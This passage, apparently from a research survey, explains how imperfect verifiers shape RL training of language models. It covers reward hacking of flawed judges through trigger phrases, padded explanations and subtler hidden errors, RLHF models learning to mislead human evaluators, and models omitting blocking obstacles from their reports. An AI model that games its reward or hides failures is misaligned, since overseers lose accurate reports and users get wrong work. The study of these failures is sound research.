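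The opposite view is that penalizing errors does reward correctness on average, because a judge with any skill penalizes wrong answers more often than correct ones. A short calculation supports this view, but also shows for which errors the first view is right.

### The average reward for being correct

Recall that with a reward of 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, a wrong answer earns 1 − *d* on average and a correct one earns *d* − *f* more. If a share *c* of the model's answers is correct, its average reward is

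(1 − *d*) + (*d* − *f*)*c*

The invented judge from the start rejects 60% of wrong answers (*d*) and 5% of correct ones (*f*). A model that is right 80% of the time gets an average reward of 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.80 = 0.84, which rises to 0.895 if the model improves to 90%. Training changes the model in whatever way raises its average reward, and being right more often is one such way as long as *d* is greater than *f*. The judge made correct answers score higher on average just by rejecting answers in which it saw errors, without certifying any as correct.

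Even a poor judge can reward correctness. Llama 3.3 70B missed nine in ten wrong steps in the Hard2Verify test, but its *d* − *f* was still 0.09, so its verdicts would on average reward correct steps slightly more than wrong ones.

### What happens when *d* − *f* changes sign

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this advantage does over a whole training run. They analyzed GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that has the model write a group of answers to each problem. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If six answers out of eight pass, each passing answer gets about +0.58 and each failing answer about −1.73.

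Let *w* be the probability that the model answers a given problem wrongly. In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer, *w* changes at the rate

−η × (*d* − *f*)/σ × [*w*(1 − *w*)]²

Here η (eta) sets the size of the training steps and σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the rewards. Both are positive, as is the squared term, so the direction of learning depends only on the sign of *d* − *f*. If *d* − *f* is positive, wrong answers disappear. If it is zero, the model drifts with no tendency to improve. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate. A judge with a *d* − *f* of 0.5 should need roughly twice as many steps as a perfect judge to get the model to the same point. As long as *d* − *f* stays positive, a noisy judge changes the rate of learning but not its fate, which explains the paper's title.

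The squared term is zero when the model always gets a problem wrong. No judge can help in that case, because the model never produces a correct answer to reward.

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems. They treated the verdicts of the test suites as the truth and then flipped a fixed share of them at random. The starting model solved about 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. After training, the results were:

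| Wrong answers rejected (*d*) | Correct answers rejected (*f*) | *d* − *f* | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 80% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 40% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved whenever *d* exceeded *f*, barely changed when the two were equal, and collapsed when *d* − *f* was −0.1, where the judge was only slightly worse than chance.

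Of the two judges with a *d* − *f* of 0.3, the strict one, which rejected every wrong answer and most correct ones, produced a better model than the lenient one. The formula suggests that the strict judge's smaller σ explains the difference. On a problem that the model gets wrong 87% of the time, the strict judge accepts so few answers that σ is only about 0.19, compared with 0.44 for the lenient judge. Dividing by the smaller number makes learning more than twice as fast. The theory predicts that the lenient judge does better late in training, but these runs were too short to reach that stage.

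The claim about where training ends up is less secure than the claim about its direction. Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the accuracies were still far apart, and Rad and colleagues leave open whether the noisy runs would have caught up. Their theory also predicts a different outcome if developers add the common penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The model then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and a weaker reward signal leaves it with more wrong answers, however long training continues.

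Some evidence seems to contradict the prediction for *d* − *f* = 0. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. But models from other families gained little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8%. Other researchers attribute the gain to a side effect of the training algorithm or to the model's existing strength. The dispute is unresolved, but none of these explanations requires random rewards to carry information about correctness, so a rising score is weak evidence that a judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

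### Errors that cost the model nothing

The theory and the experiment both assume that the judge errs at random, with the same catch rate for every wrong answer. But a real judge tends to miss the same kinds of error every time, and *d* is only an average over the wrong answers the model happens to give.

Suppose that of 100 median functions, 80 are correct, 12 crash on every list, and 8 mishandle lists of even length. The judge rejects all 12 that crash and accepts all 8 with the even-length bug. Its catch rate is 12 out of 20, or 60%, as before. It also rejects 5% of the correct functions, because it sometimes mistakes the clumsy extra branch for an error.

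| Kind of function | Number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80 | 0.95 |
| Crashes on every list | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong on lists of even length | 8 | 1 |

Being correct still raises the average reward by 0.55. But the function with the even-length bug receives more than the correct one, because it has no extra branch for the judge to wrongly flag. If false alarms were equally common for both, each would receive 0.95. Being correct therefore has zero or negative advantage over a type of error the judge never sees, no matter how many other errors the judge catches.

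The average also changes as the model learns. Crashing functions get no reward, so training soon makes them rare. Once they are gone, every remaining wrong answer has the even-length bug. The catch rate has then fallen from 60% to 0, and *d* − *f* from 0.55 to −0.05, even though the judge has not changed. A developer who relied on a catch rate measured before training would overestimate how many wrong answers the judge now catches.

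Rad and colleagues' formula gives the direction of learning at each moment, even when *d* and *f* change over time, but it doesn't predict how they will change. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a theory of errors that a model can learn to exploit. Experiments that flip verdicts at random can't fill that gap, and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) acknowledges that its controlled experiments do not model persistent blind spots. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built such blind spots into a checker and found that the checker's initial error rate did not predict how training would turn out.

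### Why the sign of the reward doesn't matter

In standard training, giving 0 for a pass and −1 for a failure has the same average effect as giving 1 and 0, so developers can't account for how little a pass proves just by removing the positive reward.

For each answer *y* that the model writes, with probability π(*y*), the algorithm computes ∇ log π(*y*), the change to the model's parameters that would make that answer more likely. It multiplies this change by the answer's reward. The average of these products over all the answers the model might write is the policy gradient, the direction in which training moves the model.

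Adding a constant *b* to every reward doesn't change the average policy gradient, because it only adds *b* times the average of ∇ log π(*y*), which is always zero. In that average, each answer contributes π(*y*) × ∇ log π(*y*), which equals ∇π(*y*), the change in its probability. The probabilities of all answers always add up to 1, so a model can't make every answer more likely at once, and the changes cancel.

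Imagine a model that can write only three median functions and has one adjustable score for each, with higher scores giving higher probabilities. The judge rejects only the function that crashes. For the usual way of turning scores into probabilities, the push on each score is the function's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward:

| Function | Probability | Push with rewards of 1 and 0 | Push with rewards of 0 and −1 |
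|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.5 | 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.10 | 0.5 × (0 + 0.2) = +0.10 |
| Wrong on lists of even length | 0.3 | 0.3 × (1 − 0.8) = +0.06 | 0.3 × (0 + 0.2) = +0.06 |
| Crashes | 0.2 | 0.2 × (0 − 0.8) = −0.16 | 0.2 × (−1 + 0.2) = −0.16 |

In the last column, the judge only penalizes crashes, yet the function with the hidden even-length bug still becomes more likely. The probabilities must sum to one, so this function gains some of the probability that the crashing function loses.

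The correct function gains more here only because it started out more common. If the bug had been more common, it would have gained more. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a general condition for hidden errors to become more common relative to correct answers. One part of the condition depends on whether changes that favor correct answers over rejected ones favor hidden errors even more, as might happen if the hidden errors are formatted especially tidily. The other part grows with the hidden errors' current share of accepted answers, so once they are common they tend to become more common.

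Developers have long used the freedom to add a constant to the rewards. Weaver (2013), in *The Optimal Reward Baseline for Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning*, showed that subtracting a constant changes how much the estimated gradient varies between samples without adding bias, and that the best constant is close to the long-run average reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more general rule that the number subtracted must not depend on which answer the model wrote. GRPO subtracts the group average anyway, so six passes and two failures produce the same +0.58 and −1.73 under either scheme. However, when developers train on answers from an older version of the model, the changes a constant causes no longer cancel, and it can affect what the model learns (*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, 2025).

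### Learning only from failures

A developer can go further than changing the sign and make the algorithm ignore passing answers. This choice matters in practice because the algorithm learns from only a few answers to each problem and takes steps of limited precision. In theory it would make no difference, because the probabilities of passing and failing add up to 1, so lowering the probability of failing is the same as raising the probability of passing.

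Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained models on 7,500 mathematics problems using only the passing answers or only the failing ones. Raising the probability of one passing answer takes probability from all others, including other correct answers. When training lowers the probability of a failing answer, that probability spreads over the alternatives that were already likely under the model. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained only on passes did better than the starting model on the first attempt, but worse when each had more than eight attempts at a problem. Trained only on failures, it did at least as well as the starting model for any number of attempts up to 256.

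Zhu and colleagues had answer keys, so nearly all of their passing answers had the right result. Their experiment shows that learning from failures keeps a model's answers varied, but not that it protects against hidden errors. Xu and colleagues designed Negative-Only Policy Optimization, or NOPO, for checks that many wrong answers pass. One training step works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to a problem, and the checker passes or fails each one.
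2. The algorithm calculates the share of the 16 that passed.
3. It makes each failed answer less likely, multiplying the strength of the push by that share.
4. It gives the passing answers no push of their own.

The share in step 2 stops the algorithm from acting when all 16 answers fail, because the weight is then zero. Pushing all of them down wouldn't indicate where the probability should go, and the model might just move to new kinds of failure. With 4 passes and 12 failures, each failure gets a weight of 0.25, for a total of 3. With 12 passes and 4 failures, each failure gets 0.75, and the total is again 3. NOPO therefore uses the number of passes, but nothing else about them.

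A second safeguard weakens the push on an answer as its probability π falls below its probability π₀ under the starting model. The quantity that training minimizes for each failed answer is

(2/β) × ln(1 + (π/π₀)^β)

With the setting Xu and colleagues used, β = 0.1, the push falls to about half its initial strength once the answer is 22,000 times less likely than at the start. An answer of 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that models write) reaches that point if each token becomes just 1% less likely.

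### What NOPO gained and what it cost

Xu and colleagues tested NOPO on two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion parameters. For three sets of programming problems, they used only the few public tests in training (an average of 1.9 per problem for CodeContests) and the full test suites in the final evaluation. For logic puzzles, they checked only the format and the permitted values, not the clues. For olympiad mathematics, the model checked its own answers and was told to reject one only for a specific error that changed the result.

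These checks almost never rejected a correct answer. The programming and logic checks couldn't, since they tested only conditions that every correct answer must meet. But depending on the task and model, 20% to 78% of the answers that passed were wrong. The checks caught 82% to 91% of the wrong answers in programming, 35% to 56% in the logic puzzles and only 9% to 13% in mathematics.

Averaged over the five tasks, the smaller model solved 46.9% of problems within 16 attempts before training, 48.9% after GRPO and 52.9% after NOPO. The larger model went from 44.9% to 48.3% with GRPO and 52.1% with NOPO. But the number of attempts makes a great difference, as the smaller model's results on CodeContests show:

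| Training | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 16 | Solved within 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| GRPO | 37% | 44% | 49% |
| NOPO | 27% | 50% | 67% |

A user who wants one answer is much better off with GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, another programming set, NOPO even left first-attempt accuracy slightly below that of the untrained model. NOPO's advantage appears only when someone can pick out the right answer from many, as Xu and colleagues could with the full test suites. Someone with only the public tests would have to choose among the answers that pass. On TACO, the hardest of the programming sets, about two thirds of the untrained models' passing answers were wrong.

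GRPO's first-attempt result is also good evidence that rewarding answers for passing an imperfect test can reward correctness. GRPO reinforced every answer that passed the public tests. About a fifth of those answers were wrong at the start of training, but the share of correct first attempts rose from 25% to 37%. The calculation of *d* − *f* predicts an improvement, because the tests caught 91% of wrong answers and rejected no correct ones.

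NOPO depends on the catch rate too. On the olympiad problems, the checker caught few errors, which left little to learn from. NOPO scored 0.9 points higher than GRPO with one model and 0.5 points lower with the other. Training for too long can also make the model's output increasingly random, so Xu and colleagues used the last version saved before this happened. In the main experiments, they trained and tested on the same problems, although NOPO also did best on programming sets not used in training.

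Ignoring passing answers stops the algorithm from directly reinforcing a hidden error but doesn't penalize the error, as the three median functions show. This may still help. After training on CodeContests, the share of passing answers that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% with NOPO but rose with GRPO.

### Why the training record can't identify hidden errors

Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee finding the hidden errors from the record of a training run alone, even if that record includes every prompt, answer and verdict, and the model's parameters, probabilities and gradients at each step. They assume that the verifier stays the same throughout, that it accepts every correct answer, and that nobody supplies any other information about which answers are correct.

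The proof compares two situations that produce the same record. Suppose a verifier tests median functions only on lists of odd length. In one situation, users want the mean of the two middle values of an even-length list, so only the clumsy function is correct. In the other, they want the larger of the two, as Python's *median_high* returns, so only the tidy function is correct. The verifier accepts both functions in both situations.

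Suppose training starts from the same model with the same random choices in both situations. At each step, the model writes the same answers, gets the same verdicts and changes in the same way, so the next step also starts from the same point. Any method that uses only the record must therefore reach the same conclusion about the tidy function in both situations, and in one of them the conclusion is wrong. For the general proof, Moya and colleagues swap the labels "correct" and "wrong" on all accepted answers and leave the rejected ones alone. Choosing at random doesn't help, because a method's chances of error in the two situations always add up to 1.

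The same reasoning rules out two less ambitious aims. An alarm meant to detect whether any hidden errors exist will go off just as often when every accepted answer is correct. And no training adjustment that relies on the record can guarantee fewer hidden errors without also reducing correct answers, because the same adjustment has the opposite effect in the swapped situation. This applies to penalties for drifting from the starting model and to NOPO, which uses only the verdicts and the model's own probabilities.

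This is consistent with the calculation of *d* − *f*, which compares correct answers with all wrong ones, including those the judge rejects. The theorem concerns differences among the answers the judge accepts, and it rules out only a guarantee that covers every possible definition of "correct". Anyone who knows what users usually mean by "median" can dismiss the second situation and then show that the tidy function is wrong with a single test on [1, 2, 3, 4]. A developer who reads the accepted answers has this kind of knowledge, so the theorem matters most where such knowledge is scarce or hard to get.

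Moya and colleagues supply the missing information through audits, each of which reveals whether one accepted answer is really correct. Their method lowers the probability of the wrong answers that the audits find. Before making this change, it removes any part that would immediately alter the overall acceptance rate, so the probability taken from hidden errors goes to correct answers instead of rejected ones. The proof that this works assumes that the audits cover all the hidden errors the model produces, and that the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's rewards.

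They tried it on a small language model that had to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending but the wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

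The experiment shows that audits don't need to cover every accepted answer, but the task made auditing easy, since a program can check a whole string of digits as reliably as its last two. Each audit has to certify an answer, or at least catch the errors that the verifier misses. Mathematical proofs sometimes come with certificates that make this easy. For an essay or a research plan, auditing even a quarter of the accepted answers could take more expert time than developers have.

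## What do models learn when missed errors are rewarded?

Without audits, developers usually know how many answers their judges approve, but not how many of those answers are correct. Approval can rise a long way while correctness stays the same. Suppose a model answers 60 questions out of 100 correctly, and the judge rejects 5% of the correct answers and 70% of the wrong ones. After more training the model still gets 60 right, but its errors are harder to see, and the judge now catches only 30% of them:

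| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 60 |
| Correct answers approved | 57 | 57 |
| Wrong answers approved | 12 | 28 |
| Approval rate | 69% | 85% |
| Wrong share of approved answers | 17% | 33% |

The share of right verdicts falls from 85% to 69%, but calculating that share requires knowing which answers are correct. A developer who sees only the approval rate could easily mistake the change for progress. If the judge still caught 70% of errors, the model would have to answer about 85 questions correctly to reach the same 85% approval rate.

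Better-hidden errors also reduce the reward for being correct, because the gap *d* − *f* drops from 0.65 to 0.25. Hiding errors raises approval most on tasks the model often gets wrong. If 90 of the 100 answers had been correct, the same fall in the catch rate would have raised approval by 4 points instead of 16.

### Judges who approved more and caught less

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens with human judges. They used two tasks. In one, a model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and wrote an argument for its choice. In the other, it wrote Python programs to solve problems from the APPS dataset. The researchers could measure correctness separately from the human judgments, with an answer key for the questions and an average of 34 tests for each programming problem.

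The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and the other used one fitted to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. The researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. People in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests, so the researchers instead gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule correlated with human verdicts almost as well as different people's verdicts correlated with each other (0.59 against 0.63).

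People then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the questions, 35 judges had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programs, 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. In both tasks, judges earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' wrong verdicts | Catch rate |
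|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 59.0% → 34.9% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 53.3% → 29.8% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 70.4% → 52.1% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. Wen and colleagues calculated the catch rates only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the fall. Reduced effort can't explain it either, at least for the programs, because the students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training (558 seconds on average, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them.

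The researchers also trained models directly on correctness. Those models did become more accurate, and people's tendency to accept their wrong answers rose much less. So the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning in general, seem to have caused most of the damage.

The judges' comments help explain what changed. Before training, the model's wrong arguments often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent, and their invented statistics were more convincing. The untrained model's faulty programs typically failed a judge's first test, while the trained model's could pass all three to five tests. The trained model also made fewer of the errors that judges knew to look for, such as reading past the end of a list. Its wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so judges had to rely on tests instead of reading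 the code. On one problem, the trained model's program passed 27% of the APPS tests and the untrained model's passed 58%, yet the judges accepted the trained model's program and easily found the error in the untrained model's.

### What the model could not have learned

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious problems in the code for the experiment's question-answering task. During training, the code cut each passage to fewer than 500 tokens, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that more than 85% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question. The model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward models, which received no passage at all, had no way to check it. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, the resulting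 model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then fixed the question-answering setup that used the general reward model. They gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer Llama model that could read them, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the text accounts for much of the improvement.

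Wen explained to Chandna and colleagues that human judges in an earlier study hadn't seen the whole passage either. They reply that those judges had other sources of information, and that the paper never mentions the restriction.

The critique convincingly explains what caused the result, but it doesn't overturn the human measurements. The people judging had the full passage, and they did accept more wrong answers after training. But those answers came from a model that could hardly raise its reward except by sounding convincing. The question-answering experiment therefore shows what can happen under that condition, but gives little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They didn't repeat the human study, so their own run doesn't show whether people would miss more of the improved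 model's remaining errors.

The programming result looks more reliable. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions but left the rest complete, and the two easiest tests rejected many wrong programs. However, the experiment also limited programs to 384 tokens. Chandna and colleagues point out that this limit may have encouraged dense code by itself, which weakens the evidence that the model learned to write unreadable programs because judges struggled with them. They didn't rerun this part of the experiment.

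### Training on an exact judge and on flawed ones

A cleaner test needs a task where researchers can score every answer exactly while training the model with a flawed judge. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a task, based on rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each case has ten features, such as the tool the agent wants to use and whether it has broken rules before. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features determined any decision. The model must explain a decision by naming those features. Its true score, at most 1, falls if it leaves out features that mattered or adds ones that didn't.

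The researchers trained copies of the same small model for 150 steps with different judges, while the exact program recorded the true scores. The model started at 0.73. Where they ran the training twice, the table gives both results:

| Judge used in training | Its weakness | True score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Exact program | None | 0.84, 0.91 |
| Program with outdated rules | One rule is missing | 0.88, 0.84 |
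| Language model | Sometimes misreads which features an explanation names | 0.87 |
| Program with 5% random errors | Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.82 |
| Program with 15% random errors | Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.68, 0.65 |
| Decision checker | Ignores the reasons | 0.71 |
| Sufficiency checker | Ignores unnecessary reasons | 0.67, 0.64 |

The sufficiency checker tests only whether the named features are enough to determine the decision. An explanation that names all ten features always passes, and the model moved toward naming all of them. One explanation from late in training named eight features when three had determined the decision. In the first run, the checker's score for the model reached 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67.

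Random errors of 15% did about as much damage, but the noisy judge's scores were lower than the true ones, which would have given a developer more warning. The 15% rate applied to each of ten features, so about 80% of explanations contained at least one misreading.

The decision checker failed for a different reason. Every explanation already stated the right decision and got full marks, so in 137 of the 150 steps the training algorithm had no score differences to learn from.

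Two flawed judges, the program with outdated rules and the language model, did no measurable harm. They gave some wrong scores but usually still ranked the better explanation higher, and the algorithm learns mostly from rankings. Arunkumar and colleagues could tell these judges from harmful ones before training by testing how often each judge scored the worse of two prepared explanations higher. The sufficiency checker did so 21% of the time, and the decision checker did no better than chance.

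In ten further runs with other software, models and settings, training on the sufficiency checker again always gave a lower true score than training on the exact program. In seven of them, the difference was clearly larger than the measurement error. But the difference was only 0.02 to 0.10, compared with about 0.22 originally, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the change. None of the models had more than about four billion parameters, so the size of the effect in larger models is unknown.

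### Random errors and exploitable ones

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, by contrast, seems to show that training can tolerate some verifier errors. In the main experiment, the researchers trained an eight-billion-parameter model on programming problems. Each group of answers had a fixed probability of having all its test results reversed. With 20% of groups reversed, the average score was within one point of the score from training without errors. With 30% reversed, it was about two points lower. The model did clearly worse only at 40% and above, although the uncertainty ranges allow for somewhat larger losses at the lower rates.

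Reversing every result in a group reverses the direction in which that group pushes the model. If this happens to 20% of groups, their push cancels out part of the correct push from the other 80%, leaving 60% of the original push on average. This is why so much noise can do so little harm. Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm. At a rate of only 10%, the model's best score was 0.86, compared with 0.90 without errors.

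In the same paper, the researchers also replaced the tests with a judge, a language model that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. With a four-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's true score peaked at 0.70 and then fell to 0.65, while the judge's rewards kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score reached 0.87. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct results, so rejection of good work doesn't explain the weaker judge's failure. The researchers did only one run with each judge, and the paper doesn't identify what, if anything, the model learned to exploit.

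Gupta and Joshi reconcile findings like these by asking whether a model can learn to cause the judge's error. An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct. Every wrong answer then has the same chance of passing, so the model gains nothing by being wrong in a different way. An error is exploitable if it depends on something the model can put into an answer, such as a phrase, a format or a kind of bug. If wrong answers with that feature pass more often, training can make the feature more common.

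Egashira and colleagues planted such errors in controlled arithmetic tasks. When the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without checker errors. When the trigger was opening with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64%. The model didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss of accuracy depended on how much the trigger raised the reward and how often the model already used it. Even a rare checker error can therefore severely reduce accuracy if the model finds the trigger and can repeat it at will.

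Developers also run into exploitable errors that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi describe a language-model judge that tended to approve answers opening with phrases typical of reasoning. After a model was trained against this judge, 94% of the model's outputs were just "Thought Process:". With another judge, five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly because the judge approved empty answers. Models can also adapt to a checker that wrongly rejects correct work. One model learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected answers in English.

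Random errors can still do harm. One Llama model collapsed when 30% of its rewards were reversed, although *d* − *f* was still 0.4. Models also don't always exploit a judge's weaknesses. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete programming tests raised the training reward by about 8 points but barely changed accuracy on other problems, and wrong programs didn't become more likely to pass the tests over 800 steps. Even with a list of a judge's errors, it is therefore hard to predict which ones a model will exploit.

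Human judges make both random and systematic errors. A tired judge may miss a bug and catch it the next morning, and a model can't learn much from that. But the students in Wen and colleagues' study kept writing simple tests, and the medical reviewers in the BMJ trial noticed some kinds of error more readily than others. Errors that come from a habit many judges share are more dangerous than an equal number of unrelated errors, because a model can adapt to the habit.

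### When better models make subtler errors

A verifier's catch rate can fall even when models haven't learned to fool it. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier, working without an answer key, whose catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as it judged answers from stronger models that weren't training against it. The rate probably fell because stronger models make subtler errors, as the Hard2Verify results also suggested.

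The stronger model's approved answers may even be better overall. Suppose the weaker model is right 60% of the time and the stronger one 90%, and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers from each. Out of 100 answers from the weaker model, about 70 are approved and 13 of those are wrong, or 18%. With the stronger model, about 94 are approved and 8 are wrong, or 9%. In the example at the start of this section, the share of approved answers that were wrong nearly doubled because the catch rate fell and the model was no more often correct.

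However, the verifier's approval is very weak evidence that the stronger model's answer is correct. The verifier catches only 17% of that model's wrong answers, so its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by only 1.14, compared with about 3 for the weaker model. Almost all the confidence in an approved answer comes from the model's general record, and the verifier will seldom help a user who relies on it to pick out the bad answers.

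Gupta and Joshi note that researchers have not directly measured how much the same thing happens during reinforcement learning with a verifier. A related study in their survey trained a model on medical questions, using a weak judge and a rubric. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the model hadn't really met rose from 39% to 65%. There was no such trend with a strong judge.

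### Four ways to win approval

A model can win more approval by being correct, making errors that are harder to see, making fewer claims a judge can check, or leaving out problems. Training strengthens whichever of these behaviors raises the reward, if the model already does it sometimes.

There is strong evidence that models learn to be correct. When Chandna and colleagues let the question-answering model read the passages, accuracy rose by 23 points, even though the reward model had learned only from general preferences. With the larger language-model judge in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, the score rose from 0.49 to 0.87. In both cases the model had enough information and ability to improve, and was usually rewarded for doing so.

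There is also good evidence for hidden errors, which can arise without any intention to deceive. Penalizing the errors that judges notice leaves the rest. In Wen and colleagues' study, for example, the trained model wrote fewer programs that read past the end of a list. A model can also present the same error more persuasively, as this one did with invented statistics. Gupta and Joshi mention a model trained with a judge that scored individual reasoning steps. When researchers rephrased the model's answers, 43% of its gain in reward disappeared, which suggests that much of the gain had come from wording.

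Making fewer checkable claims should raise an answer's chance of approval, because each claim is another chance for the judge to find an error. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, and the judge notices 70% of wrong claims and rejects any answer in which it notices one. An answer with ten claims then passes about 70% of the time, and one with five passes about 84% of the time, even though its claims are no more accurate. The closest evidence here is the tangled code in Wen and colleagues' study. But that code was harder to check, which is different from making fewer claims, and the token limit may have contributed to the tangling.

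Training can also teach a model to say more. The sufficiency checker penalized missing reasons but not unnecessary ones, so the model learned to give more reasons. Human judges often like detail too, and a short, cautious answer may lose to a longer one in a pairwise comparison. Whether a model learns to say less therefore depends on whether its judges penalize a false claim more than they reward an extra one.

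A model can make a judge's work much harder by not reporting a problem. If the model reports that it skipped a step because a file was missing, the judge only has to confirm the flaw, but if it says nothing, the judge has to find the flaw first. A judge who notices few errors unaided but marks down every admitted one will therefore reward models for leaving problems out of their reports.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra not to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, made these omissions much less common. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem in a separate section called "Blocker Deception".

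These results don't show why the models leave things out. Judges may have preferred reports without bad news, but OpenAI also says that the new models use fewer tokens, and a shorter report has less room for such details. The effect of the instructions shows that the models can mention obstacles, but it doesn't show what their training rewarded. Researchers could test whether penalizing admitted failures matters by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that the judge marks down admitted failures for only one of them, and comparing what the copies leave out.

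## Do critics that point out flaws make judgments more reliable?

A judge who misses most errors may do better with the help of a critic, a second model that searches an answer and reports possible flaws. The judge then only has to confirm or dismiss each report.

This could reverse the outcome of a pairwise comparison. In the earlier example, judges noticed the flaw in the tidy median function 20% of the time and mostly preferred its style, so the correct function won only 44% of comparisons. Suppose a critic points out the flaw half the time, and the judge confirms 90% of those reports. The judge's chance of seeing the flaw then rises from 20% to 56%, and the correct function wins 69% of comparisons. But critics also invent flaws. If the judge believes an invented flaw in the correct function 10% of the time, the correct function wins only 64% of comparisons.

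### Critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI ran an early test of this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained language models to criticize summaries that covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People then listed every flaw they could find in a summary, either alone or with eight critiques from the model to choose from. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws. When the model itself had written the summary, people found something to criticize 78% of the time with the critiques and 54% without them.

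People may have listed more flaws only because they were accepting bad criticisms. The researchers therefore also used summaries that people had deliberately written to mislead, each with a subtle flaw known to its writer. Readers found the intended flaw 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with the critiques. The critiques helped considerably, but readers still missed more than half of these flaws.

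The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the readers' criticisms, and considered 73% valid when readers worked alone and 71% when they had help. With help, readers made more valid criticisms per summary (0.96, up from 0.62), but the published figures imply that they also made more invalid ones (about 0.39, up from 0.23). The writers weren't neutral judges of criticisms of their own summaries, but readers had endorsed these criticisms, so people can make mistakes when confirming a flaw too.

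OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) acknowledges that people need only about ten minutes to evaluate one of these summaries. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much critics help when the judge can barely follow the answer.

### CriticGPT and invented bugs

Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, moved from summaries to code. They trained CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family, in four steps:

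1. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review.
2. The same contractors compared several critiques of the altered code.
3. The researchers fitted a reward model to these comparisons.
4. They trained CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

Judging a critique is easier for a contractor who has just inserted a bug, because they can tell whether the critique mentions it without searching the code.

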